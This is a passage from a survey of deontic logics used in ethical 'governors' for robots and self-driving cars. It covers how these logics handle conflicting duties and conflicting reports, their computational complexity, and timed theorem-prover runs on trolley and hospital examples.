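1. Find a rule for the duty whose conditions are true.
2. Find all the rules for the opposite conclusion.
3. Discard the opposing rules whose conditions are not true.
4. Check that each remaining opposing rule loses to a stronger rule on the duty's side.

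The program doesn't establish a duty if there is an opposing rule that no other rule overrides. The emergency rule supports the duty to go to the hospital, and the dinner rule opposes it because she can't be in both places. The conditions of both rules are true, but the emergency rule is stronger, so the program establishes the duty. It doesn't establish the duty to go to the dinner, because the emergency rule opposes that duty and no rule overrides the emergency rule. A person can follow these steps to see exactly why the program established one duty and not the other.

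These conclusions are also provisional. The programmer must specify which rule takes priority in each pair that might clash, and can easily miss a pair. The procedure handles one simple statement at a time, so it can't normally conclude that the woman ought to do one of two things without establishing which.

**Input/output logic** treats each rule as a pair (a, b) rather than a statement that can be true or false. If a follows from the facts, the program outputs a duty to do b. Benzmüller and colleagues prefer this approach and tested a simple version of it on their data protection case. The company has processed data unlawfully, so the rule about unlawful processing outputs a duty to erase the data. The rule about keeping the data needs lawful processing as its input. The company *ought* to have processed the data lawfully, but in this version a duty doesn't count as a fact, so that rule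 outputs nothing. Theorem provers confirmed that the data ought to be erased.

A logic that keeps duties apart from facts can fail to derive duties that follow from other duties. Suppose another rule requires anyone who goes to the hospital to bring an insurance card. The woman ought to go to the hospital but hasn't gone yet, so the simple version doesn't output a duty to bring the card. Other versions feed duties back in as inputs, which restores that duty but also brings back the conflict over the data.

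The simple version doesn't solve the dinner problem either. The promise and the emergency are both facts, so it outputs both duties. It also outputs everything they jointly entail, so it explodes. Constrained versions find the largest sets of rules whose outputs are compatible. One set contains the dinner rule and another contains the emergency rule, so somebody again has to supply the ranking. Engesser and Ciabattoni add that constrained versions can't express rules about other rules.

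In 2026, Engesser and Ciabattoni proposed **lightweight deontic logic**, which avoids explosion by restricting which formulas are allowed. An obligation can apply to a simple statement, such as "she goes to the dinner", but not to a compound one, such as "she goes to the dinner and doesn't go". Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit school of philosophy that understood each command as having a single goal, partly inspired this restriction. The explosion proof stops at line 3, which isn't a legitimate formula in this logic, and Ross's paradox disappears for the same reason. Going to the dinner can be both obligatory and forbidden without anything else following.

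The designer gives each rule a weight, and the program then adds up the weights of the rules that each option would break and chooses the option with the lowest total. If the dinner rule has weight 1 and the emergency rule has weight 5, the total is 1 for going to the hospital, 5 for going to the dinner and 6 for staying at home. In the surgeon example, once Jones has failed to operate, keeping quiet breaks one rule and misleading the patient breaks two, so keeping quiet is better whatever the weights are.

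The logic can no longer express a duty to do one thing or another, such as to pay by cash or card. Adding up weights is also risky, because with the weights above, six trivial rules of weight 1 would together outweigh the child's emergency. The designer therefore has to consider larger combinations of rules as well as pairs, and Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that the weights need careful choice when several rules interact.

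In another example, the machine has incomplete information. A self-driving car detects an emergency vehicle approaching from behind but has no information about whether there is a cyclist on its right. Failing to move right for the emergency vehicle carries a penalty of 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there carries a penalty of 2. The program's decision is based on the worst case, so the car stays where it is, which is the wrong choice if there is no cyclist.

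Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that what seems best to the machine is in fact best if the rules refer to the machine's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. In the revised example, the car must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist. It now complies by staying put, but the emergency vehicle is stuck behind it either way.

Researchers have not agreed on which of these logics is best. Benzmüller and colleagues expect the question to stay open for a long time and suspect the answer may depend on the application. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) therefore presents LogiKEy, a workbench that expresses many deontic logics in one more powerful language. A designer can run the same example in several logics and switch to another if the conclusions are unacceptable.

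### When two duties rank equally

Ranking a child's emergency above a dinner is easy. Suppose instead that the woman has twins, Anna and Ben, at different schools. Both schools call at the same moment to report equally serious emergencies, and she can get to only one school.

Defaults now give two consistent sets of conclusions, one for each twin. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* describes two ways he derives duties in such cases. The credulous way accepts any duty that at least one set supports, which allows moral conflicts, while the sceptical way rules them out by accepting only duties that every set supports. Constrained input/output logic offers a similar choice.

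| Approach | Duties it derives | Acts that break none of those duties |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional obligations | To go to one twin or the other | Going to either twin |
| Defaults, credulous | To go to Anna, and to go to Ben | None |
| Defaults, sceptical | To go to one twin or the other | Going to either twin |
| Defeasible deontic logic | None | Going to either twin, or staying at home |
| Lightweight deontic logic | To go to Anna, and to go to Ben | None, but going to either twin costs least |

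In defeasible deontic logic, the rules for Anna and Ben defeat each other, so the program establishes no duty, and a governor that only blocks violations would let the woman stay at home. A programmer could fix this by adding a rule that she must go to at least one twin, but only after realising that the tie could happen. Credulous defaults have the opposite problem, because a governor that enforced every duty would block both journeys.

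The other approaches sensibly exclude staying at home and leave the choice between the twins open, so a tie-breaker such as distance or a coin toss could settle it. A designer could still guarantee something about the program when the conflict is perfectly balanced, but the guarantee would be less specific. The designer could prove that the program will send her to one of her children, but not which one.

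### Wright's objection

Wright thinks many logicians are trying to solve the wrong problem, at least in law. In one example, a statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. If duties extend to their consequences only when the act is permissible, the logic implies that the court ought to punish her and ought not to punish her. It doesn't imply that the court ought to imprison her, so there is no explosion, but the court still doesn't know what to do. In Wright's view, a conflict should prompt someone to change a rule or rank one above the other, but these logics let both duties stand.

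Sceptical reasoning doesn't satisfy Wright either, because it leaves the minor's punishment undecided. Wright instead proposes a program that adds an open-ended exception, "unless this rule is qualified", to each rule and lists the consistent ways to resolve the case. The court can qualify the rule about killers and spare her, or qualify the rule about minors and punish her. It could also qualify both rules, but that would settle nothing, so the program also requires a ruling. That leaves two options, and the program requires choosing exactly one.

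Wright also tries the method on a shooting in self-defence. The program first gives two answers, one in which the law against murder forbids the shooting and one in which the right to self-defence permits it. Criminal law settled this question long ago, so Wright adds self-defence as an explicit exception to the murder rule. The program then gives only the answer that permits the shooting. The murder rule keeps its open-ended exception in case a later shooting raises a new question, such as insanity.

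This design is based on Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law, which holds that people who disagree about their rights have no authority to impose their private judgement on each other and so need public institutions to decide. Wright (2018) had already argued in *Rightful Machines* that a dilemma between strict legal duties is a reason to revise the law rather than to choose which duty to break. On this view, an engineer who programs a self-driving car to rank one traffic law above another is making a decision that belongs to a legislature or a court.

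This is persuasive for conflicts that somebody can find in advance, for instance by running the rules on simulated cases. It helps much less when a car reaches the stop sign at the military base before any court has considered the conflict. Wright's program can derive that the car must either stop or drive on, but it cannot choose between them. A court ruling might take months, and a court would not want to hear the dinner case at all.

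Wright's disagreement with the other approaches is also fairly narrow. Once a court has ruled, somebody has to write the ruling into the program, where it works like any other exception or priority. Wright also requires the priority to be explicit and set by someone entitled to do so. Peterson similarly concludes, without using Kant's theory of law, that somebody outside the logic has to decide which duty prevails, so ethical machines would need constant interaction with people. Peterson adds that people often don't know what to do in these cases either.

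Nallur's pessimism about contradictions is therefore only partly justified. Several logics can handle the examples of the surgeon and the unlawfully processed data, and can also stop a real conflict between duties from affecting unrelated actions. But logic alone can't establish that a sick child matters more than a dinner, so a designer has to supply that priority. The designer can still prove things about the program's conclusions, but the value of the proof depends on whether the priority is right.

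### Conflicting reports

So far the facts have been certain. If the babysitter writes that the child has a dangerous fever but the grandmother writes that the child is fine, ranking emergencies above dinners doesn't help the program decide whether there is an emergency.

In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed a method for this kind of problem. An "adjudicator" program receives reports from other machines and holds each belief at one of four levels:

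1. At least one other source believes the claim.
2. It is more reasonable to believe the claim than to suspend judgement.
3. It is more reasonable to believe the claim than to believe its opposite.
4. Every source believes the claim.

How reasonable a belief is depends roughly on how many sources hold it. Even a source that contradicts itself doesn't cause an explosion, because the adjudicator reasons about what each source believes instead of adding the reports to its own premises.

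In their example, a military squad has intelligence that terrorists are preparing an attack in an old hospital building, but there may be civilians inside. The squad may destroy the building only if doing so satisfies the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle about acts with both good and bad consequences. The doctrine requires, among other things, that the good outweigh the bad by a sufficient margin, and the reports conflict on whether it does.

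A high-altitude drone detects nobody in the building, so there would be no attack to prevent. The adjudicator believes at level 3 that the condition fails. A software bug then makes a low-altitude drone report that someone is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator treats this drone as neutral, and its belief drops to level 2. Next, a soldier's wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon, which suggests that the condition is met, and the belief drops to level 1. Finally, the squad repairs the low-altitude drone and sends it back. The drone detects through a window that the two people are civilians and that the "weapon" is a car engine. The belief returns to level 3, and the adjudicator concludes that destroying the building would be wrong.

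That is the right answer, but the method reaches it partly by luck. Both drones' reports imply that the condition fails, but one reports that the building is empty and the other that there are civilians inside. The high-altitude drone is wrong, and its error counts as much as the other drone's accurate observation. One more mistaken radar on the other side would have split the sources evenly.

Bringsjord and colleagues had implemented only part of the reasoning in their theorem prover, and they assumed that the machines could already turn what they sensed into logical formulas. They also said they were not trying to solve ethical dilemmas. The method might establish that the child is ill, but the program would still need a rule that puts the hospital before the dinner.

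## How reasoning time grows with the rules, shown by complexity theorems

Most repairs that let a program choose between conflicting duties make it compare alternatives, such as possible worlds or consistent sets of rules. The number of alternatives can grow very fast as people add rules. Complexity theory studies this growth by counting an algorithm's steps instead of seconds, because a faster computer takes the same steps in less time. Theorists usually count the steps for the slowest input of a given size, called the worst case.

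Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to show how reasoning time can grow. A customer who scores each ingredient separately and takes everything above a certain score looks at each ingredient once, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the time. But the salad might then contain both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes, which the customer loves separately but can't stand together. To be sure of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n ingredients, so 30 ingredients give more than a billion. Considering one salad a second would take 34 years.

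Rules pose the same problem. Someone who checks each traffic law in isolation will never find the conflict at the military base.

### What a faster computer buys

Suppose a program has to go through every combination of answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a robot enters each room on a corridor, and each combination takes one step.

| Yes-or-no items | Time at a billion steps a second | Time at a trillion steps a second |
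|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 50 | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 36 years | 13 days |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 37 years |

(Stenseke's preprint gives 37 billion years for 60 items at a billion steps a second, which is a billion times too long.)

In 13 days, the slower machine can handle 50 items and the faster one can handle 60. A thousandfold speed-up adds only about ten items because each extra item doubles the work, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. A millionfold speed-up would add about twenty.

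Now suppose the number of steps is the cube of the number of items. In a second, the slower machine handles 1,000 items and the faster one 10,000, so the same speed-up multiplies the number of items by ten instead of adding ten. Nallur's remark that faster computers can remedy slow reasoning is reasonable for cubic growth but not for exponential growth, so whether it applies to a governor depends on which kind its logic has.

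### From P to undecidable

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by the time or memory they require.

P is the class of tractable questions, meaning those that some algorithm can answer in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The question of whether a plan breaks the rule "never enter room 4" is in P, because a program only has to read through the plan to answer it.

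NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. Suppose a robot has 50 possible errands tonight and many rules of the form "do errand 3, or do errand 8, or skip errand 20". Given a list of errands to do, the robot can check it against all the rules almost instantly. Deciding whether any list satisfies all the rules is the satisfiability problem for propositional logic, which Stephen Cook proved NP-complete in 1971. This means that the problem is in NP and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

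The class co-NP is the counterpart to NP, containing problems for which a program can quickly check a counterexample. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from propositional premises is co-NP-complete. It belongs to co-NP because a single case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false shows that the conclusion doesn't follow.

PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer using memory limited to a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. Suppose that visitors may interfere after each errand, and the robot has to work out whether it can keep to the rules whatever they do. A program can explore one sequence of events at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but the number of sequences may grow exponentially with the input's size.

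EXPTIME contains the questions a program can answer in an exponential number of steps. Stenseke's example is a logic for reasoning about the effects of computer programs, whose satisfiability problem is EXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponentially many steps, though just writing the solution down may take exponentially long. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME includes the ones before it.

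Undecidable questions are beyond all of these classes. No algorithm answers them correctly in every case, however much time and memory it has.

### Where the governors' logics fall

| Logic | Difficulty of the general problem |
|---|---|
| Propositional logic, all facts known | In P |
| Propositional logic, some facts unknown | NP-complete |
| SDL without nested obligations | NP-complete |
| SDL in full | PSPACE-complete |
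| Logic of agency, one agent | NP-complete |
| Logic of agency, two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Logic of agency with groups | Can be undecidable |
| Default logic (propositional) | Between NP and PSPACE |
| Input/output logic | At least NP or co-NP, and within PSPACE |
| Defeasible deontic logic | In P |
| First-order logic | Undecidable |

Except in the rows marked P, "difficulty" means how hard it is to tell whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, or whether a conclusion follows from them.

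Reasoning in propositional logic takes little computing time when the sensors supply every fact, as in Arkin's prototype. If the governor has to reason with some facts missing, it has to solve the satisfiability problem.

The relevant theorem for **SDL** is Richard Ladner's from 1977. Stenseke cites it for several logics of necessity, and it also applies to SDL, which lies between two of them in strength. Reasoning can take a long time when obligations and permissions are nested inside one another. Each permission requires an acceptable world in which somebody uses it, and any permissions in that world require further worlds, so the number of worlds can double at each level. Rules for machines seldom have that many levels. "The robot may enter the ward" contains no second permission, so one world per permission is enough, and the problem is then only NP-complete.

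Reasoning in **logics of agency** takes more computation, and the 2006 hospital demonstration used one of these logics. In them, an agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every outcome compatible with the agent's current choice. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard proved in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) that satisfiability in versions without operators for time is NP-complete for one agent but NEXPTIME-complete for two or more.

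The jump occurs because the agents choose independently, so every choice by one must be compatible with every choice by the others. With robots R1 and R2, the outcomes form a grid in which R1 picks the row and R2 picks the column. The hospital example needed only two rows and two columns. Other formulas can require exponentially many of each, and the program has to fill in every cell consistently with both its row and its column.

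The logic used by Bringsjord and colleagues also had an operator for obligation, and adding an operator can't make the general reasoning problem easier. They considered it an advantage that their logic was decidable, but reasoning in a decidable logic can still be too slow to be practical.

Reasoning about groups is harder still. If two robots have to lift a patient together, neither alone sees to it that the patient is lifted. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) describes an operator for such cases, which applies when a group ensures that something is true regardless of what everyone else chooses. The group's options are the combinations of its members' options. Stenseke cites a 2014 proof by Schwarzentruber and Semmling that satisfiability is undecidable for a fragment of the logic of agency, one that philosophers use to build theories of what agents ought to do.

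**Default logic** was one of the better ways to deal with the dinner and the sick child. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that it is probably harder than classical propositional logic. The program has to choose which defaults to apply and then check that nothing blocks them, and each check is a satisfiability problem. Stenseke reports that Sun and Robaldo showed in 2017 that the decision problems of **input/output logic** are at least as hard as the hardest in NP or co-NP, and at most about as hard as those of default logic.

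**First-order logic** can express rules about every member of a group, such as "no robot may injure any human". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is logically valid. Designers can often avoid the problem by fixing a list of individuals. In a ward with two robots and 30 patients, a rule about every robot and every patient becomes 60 propositional rules. The number grows quickly if a rule mentions several individuals at once, since a rule about any three of 100 people and objects becomes a million rules. The rules also don't cover anyone who isn't on the list, such as a visitor.

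### Why defeasible deontic logic is fast

Defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules override weaker ones, is the exception among the logics that can handle conflicts because reasoning with it can be tractable. Stenseke cites Governatori and colleagues, who proved this in 2013 for a version with two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule prohibits it, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it.

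The logic is fast because the program never makes assumptions. It goes through the rules, establishes or rejects whatever conclusions it can, and repeats this with the new results until nothing changes. As long as the facts stay fixed, it never takes back a result, so there can't be more useful rounds than statements to settle. Even a crude program compares each rule with every other rule at most once per round. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 statements, it makes at most about a billion comparisons. Doubling both numbers multiplies this maximum by eight, so faster hardware helps a great deal.

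The drawback is that the rules can use only simple statements and their negations. They cannot express a single duty to go to one twin or the other, or an obligation inside another obligation.

The program also can't reason by cases. Suppose a robot must not vacuum if the patient is asleep, because the noise would wake her, and must not vacuum if she is awake, because she might trip over the cable. The robot can't tell whether she is asleep. In classical logic, she is either asleep or awake, so the robot must not vacuum. The defeasible program establishes neither condition, so it derives no prohibition, and a governor that only blocks violations lets the robot vacuum. A programmer who notices the gap can add a rule. Classical logic avoids the gap by reasoning by cases, but this makes it very slow, because 50 unknown facts give 2⁵⁰ cases.

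### Judging a whole plan

Reasoning time can depend on the ethical principle as well as the logic, because some principles require a program to consider what else the machine could have done.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, studied this for machines that plan several actions ahead. In their model, a situation is a list of facts, and actions change facts when certain conditions hold. Events such as a tram moving forward happen automatically at set times. A designer gives each action and each fact a number that is positive if it is morally good, negative if bad and zero if neutral.

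They tested six principles on two well-known thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the tram's path. The designer assigns a value of 5 to the survival of the five and −5 to their death, and 1 to the one man's survival and −1 to his death. Acting gives a total of 4 in both problems, and doing nothing gives −4. The designer also marks pushing as bad in itself.

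| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Yes | No | In P |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome has a higher total | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Skipping actions would not avoid any of the harm | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | No harm helps to achieve the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
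| Double effect | Its actions and goals are acceptable, no harm is a means, and the total is positive | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's First Law | No other plan would avoid any of the harm | No | No | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological check examines each action only once. It is this fast because someone has already decided which actions are bad in themselves, which is most of the ethical work. An earlier analysis (Reynolds, 2005) set the problem up differently and found that both deontology and consequentialism take exponential time in the worst case. A complexity result for "deontology" therefore applies only to a particular formalization of it.

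"Do no harm" is much harder to check because harm can depend on a combination of actions. Suppose a robot gives a patient two sedatives, either of which would be enough to make her fall. If the robot skips one of them, she still falls, so testing the actions one at a time would suggest that neither caused the harm. A program also has to test what happens if the robot skips both. For a plan of 50 actions, there are 2⁵⁰ selections of actions to skip.

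Lindner and colleagues proved that no algorithm can quickly check every plan for avoidable harm unless P equals NP. They showed how to turn any instance of a standard NP-complete satisfiability problem into a plan. The plan contains an action for each statement in the formula, and keeping or skipping the action corresponds to making the statement true or false. The machine can avoid the harm only if some selection of actions makes the whole formula true. A fast algorithm for checking plans could therefore also solve these satisfiability problems quickly.

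Utilitarianism and Asimov's law are harder still, because the program has to consider entirely different plans as well as shortened versions of the one it was given. A ward with 50 yes-or-no features has up to 2⁵⁰ possible states, and reaching a better state may require a very long sequence of actions.

Having the governor only check plans, while another program finds them, helps somewhat. But finding a plan that reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete in this model, even if the planner uses only actions that deontology permits. The planner also has to search again each time the governor rejects a plan.

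Asimov's law also shows why slow reasoning and contradiction need different remedies. Pulling the lever causes the death of one man who would otherwise have lived, and doing nothing lets five people die whom the lever would have saved, so the law forbids both. In both thought experiments, no plan is permissible. A governor with an infinitely fast computer would work this out immediately but still have no plan to recommend.

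### Stenseke's case against perfect moral machines

Stenseke surveys results of this kind for the main schools of ethics and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

Consequentialist theories judge acts by their outcomes. Suppose a program following such a theory can get the value of any plan instantly. To choose the best single action out of n, it needs n values. If a plan can contain up to two actions, it needs n(n + 1)/2. If a plan can contain any number of the actions, it needs 2ⁿ − 1, and even more if their order matters. With four actions, there are 15 plans when order doesn't matter and 64 when it does. With ten actions, there are 1,023 and 9,864,100.

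A real machine also has to predict outcomes, often using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. The calculation is easy when each event depends only on the one before, but the designer would have to show that events in the world follow this pattern.

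Other people make an agent's reasoning harder still, because they make predictions too. In one method that Stenseke describes, an agent models what others believe about what it believes, and so on to a fixed depth. An agent that considers four models at each of four levels must solve 256 planning problems, each of a PSPACE-complete type. In experiments, human players reasoned to an average depth of about 1.5.

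Some rules take less time to check. For example, checking actions against a simple version of the golden rule (would I accept this if somebody did it to me?) takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the number of preferences. However, that version would require a judge to refuse to send anyone to prison, because the judge wouldn't want to go there.

Stenseke's conclusion is sound if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best answer to every possible problem in a reasonable time. No human meets that standard either. Stenseke suggests that moral theories should not demand calculations that the agents following them can't perform, and that builders should aim for the best a machine can do with limited resources. A governor needs only to stop unacceptable actions, which it can do without finding the best one.

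### When the prover hasn't answered

A faster computer helps at least a little with every decidable problem, but it can't settle an undecidable one, such as whether a conclusion follows from premises in first-order logic. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 implies that a suitable theorem prover will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but the prover may search forever if it doesn't. After an hour without an answer, the user can't tell whether the proof is a minute away or doesn't exist. A machine a thousand times faster would do that work in 3.6 seconds, but the user still couldn't tell.

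For some logics, a governor can escape this by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof, while the other checks finite situations for one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Stenseke describes this method for the logic of programs, where one of the two searches must eventually succeed.

In first-order logic, the search for a proof and the search for a finite counterexample can both fail. Suppose a hospital has at least one incident report, and each report must be reviewed in a later report. No report is later than itself, and if one report is later than a second, which is later than a third, then the first is also later than the third. Together, these premises require infinitely many reports. They don't imply that the robot must stop, so the search for a proof of that conclusion can't succeed. But the premises can't all be true in a finite situation, so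 the search for a finite counterexample can't succeed either.

A robot has to do something in the meantime, so its designers need to set a deadline and decide in advance what happens when it passes. The right choice depends on what the governor does with a missing proof:

- A governor that allows an action only if it can prove the action permissible will block everything it hasn't finished thinking about. This suits an armed robot, which can hold its fire.
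- A governor that blocks an action only if it can prove the action forbidden will let everything else through. This is dangerous if the action can't be undone.
- A robot that hands out medicine can do harm either way. It needs a fallback that somebody has already checked, such as calling a nurse while it continues the current treatment.

The human fallback that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed also covers missed deadlines, if the designers treat running out of time as a failure to reach a verdict. An action may still be forbidden even if the prover has not found a proof of that in time, so running out of time is not a reason to go ahead.

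The same precautions make sense for decidable logics, since a robot with a tenth of a second to act can't wait 13 days for an answer, even one that is certain to come.

### Rare worst cases and small rule sets

However, these theorems describe the worst case, and hospitals don't set out to write worst-case rules. A typical rule set may have a structure that makes it easy to reason with, and measured run times are often far shorter than you would expect from the theorems alone.

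The rule set may also be small. Twenty yes-or-no items have about a million combinations, which a computer checking a billion a second can get through in about a thousandth of a second. A plan of ten actions has only 1,024 possible sets of actions to skip, so Lindner and colleagues' harm check is practical for short plans even though it is co-NP-complete.

A large rule set can be manageable too, if the difficult part is small. Stenseke notes that for many NP-hard problems, the time grows explosively with only one feature of the input. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 rules but never more than 12 uncertain facts at once. Checking every rule in each of the 4,096 possible cases takes about 41 million steps, or 0.04 seconds.

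Conversely, a problem can be tractable, meaning that an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and still be slow to solve. Bringsjord and colleagues expected an ethical code and its background knowledge to come to no more than four million formulas. With four million formulas, a polynomial algorithm that took the cube of that number of steps would need about 2,000 years on a machine doing a billion steps a second. An algorithm that looked at each formula once, which is also polynomial, would need four thousandths of a second.

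Designers need more than a logic's complexity class to show that a particular governor will be quick enough, and what else they need depends on the class. With defeasible deontic logic, they can calculate an upper limit on reasoning time from the number of rules. With default logic or full SDL, they need some further fact about their own rules, such as a limit on the number of uncertain facts, and they have to make sure it remains true when somebody adds a rule. A record of fast answers is weaker evidence, because situations in which many rules conflict are probably unusual and may be missing from the record.

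### What depends on P versus NP

Many of these results are conditional. If P and NP are different classes, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has published a proof that they differ. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that the question has been open since 1971 and that most researchers believe the classes differ. AI systems solved several related problems in 2026, so statements about this one may be out of date.

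Whether P = NP was still an open question at the end of November 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) then put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. A few days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumours of unpublished results in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, but these rumours don't settle the question.

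Aaronson had earlier lowered the figure from 97% to 95%, after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic form of the satisfiability problem must grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no items. Many people assumed it was true, and if it had been, the table of running times above would have applied, at least roughly, to NP-complete problems in general. Now the table describes only programs that try every combination.

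The difference could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm needed 2 to the power of the square root of n steps. This grows faster than any polynomial, but a machine doing a billion steps a second could handle 2,500 items in 13 days, and one a thousand times faster could handle 3,600 in the same time. The speed-up would buy 1,100 more items instead of ten. The new algorithms may still not be practical, since an algorithm can be better in theory and yet run slower than older ones on any input that people actually have.

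If P equals NP, then satisfiability, propositional default logic, input/output logic and the "do no harm" check all have polynomial-time algorithms, although the exponents might be too high for practical use. Full SDL and the utilitarian check might still be intractable, because PSPACE could be larger than P even then.

The results for the hardest logics hold whether or not P equals NP. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems in EXPTIME are outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NEXPTIME-complete problem, including satisfiability in the logic of two independent agents. First-order logic is also undecidable either way.

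## What faster hardware has and has not bought, shown by timed runs

To find out how long a governor will take in ordinary use, someone has to run it and time it, because worst-case theorems cover only the hardest cases. Few researchers have done this for ethical reasoning, and the problems they timed were very small.

### Two seconds for a trolley problem

The most ambitious of these programs checks actions against the doctrine of double effect, the principle that the military squad had to satisfy before destroying the old hospital building. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, allow an action under these conditions:

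1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

They also wanted to require that the agent would rather not have to act, but they left this condition out of the program because it needs reasoning about how things might have been otherwise, which is hard to compute.

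Standard deontic logic (SDL) can't express intentions or the order of events, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It extends first-order logic with axioms about how events change the world and operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do at a given time.

Treating "knows" as an ordinary first-order relation lets an existing prover do the reasoning quickly, but it can create contradictions. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Moe owns the knife. Because "Moe" and "the owner of the knife" refer to the same person, a first-order prover can substitute one for the other and conclude that the detective knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premises. The safe alternative is to encode all the logic's rules of inference in first-order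 logic, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe as "excruciatingly slow".

Their own program, ShadowProver, replaces each statement about knowledge or intention with a plain symbol and runs a first-order prover on the result. The prover can't swap names inside a symbol, so the contradiction about Moe doesn't arise. ShadowProver then applies the special rules for knowledge and intention, and alternates between the prover and these rules.

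The test cases were versions of the trolley and footbridge problems, with two people in danger instead of five. The program approved switching the trolley to the other track and rejected pushing someone in front of it, because pushing uses the victim as a means of stopping the trolley.

Simulating what would happen with and without the action took most of the run time, 1.7 seconds for the switch. Checking whether the harm was a means to an end took 0.49 seconds for the switch but only 0.055 seconds for the push, probably because a single violation is enough to settle the question. The remaining checks took 0.57 seconds in total for both problems. A verdict took about 2.1 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres.

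### Hyper and the cost of translation

Hyper, the prover that repeated the 2006 hospital example in SDL, found its proof much faster. But SDL is a far simpler logic, and the example has only about a dozen formulas. Furbach and colleagues also ran Hyper on a version of Chisholm's paradox about a thief, who ought not to steal but does, and therefore ought to be punished. For comparison, they ran both examples on another program, Pellet, which can read them without the last translation step.

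| Problem | Program | Formulas | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, switch | Double-effect program | 39 | About 2.5 s |
| Trolley, push | Double-effect program | 38 | About 1.7 s |
| Hospital robots | Hyper | About 12 | 0.048 s, or 2.6 s with translation |
| Hospital robots | Pellet | About 12 | 2.5 s |
| Thief | Hyper | 4 | 0.03 s, or 1.7 s with translation |
| Thief | Pellet | 4 | 2.3 s |

(The trolley times split the 0.57 seconds evenly between the two problems.)

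Neither team said which computer it used, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they are still encouraging. Translation accounts for 98% of Hyper's time on the hospital example, and a hospital could translate the fixed rules before the robot's shift begins. On a machine 20 times as fast, the double-effect program would need about a tenth of a second.

Two trolley problems of almost the same size are not enough to work out how the times would grow with more rules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect to run into efficiency problems eventually, because their logic includes first-order logic, which is undecidable.

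The thief example also shows a limit to what speed can do. The usual SDL translation of the story is contradictory, and Hyper detected this in 0.03 seconds. That helps a designer check a set of rules, but without the check, a governor could prove a harmful action permissible from contradictory rules just as quickly.

### Saving the answer as a rule

Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, counted steps instead of seconds, so their results don't depend on the computer. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions. Every action had a fixed value between −40 and 40, which a program could learn only by trying the action. They compared three programs over 300 decisions:

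- An exhaustive program tried every action in a situation. Whenever the situation came up again, it compared all the recorded values and chose the best.
- A satisficing program chose the first action it found with a positive value.
- A hybrid searched as thoroughly as the exhaustive program but then saved its answer as a rule of the form "in situation X, do action Y".

After about 100 decisions, all three programs had nearly settled on their choices. The satisficing program was much faster than the exhaustive one, but its choices were only acceptable. The hybrid found the best actions using a twentieth of the exhaustive program's resources.

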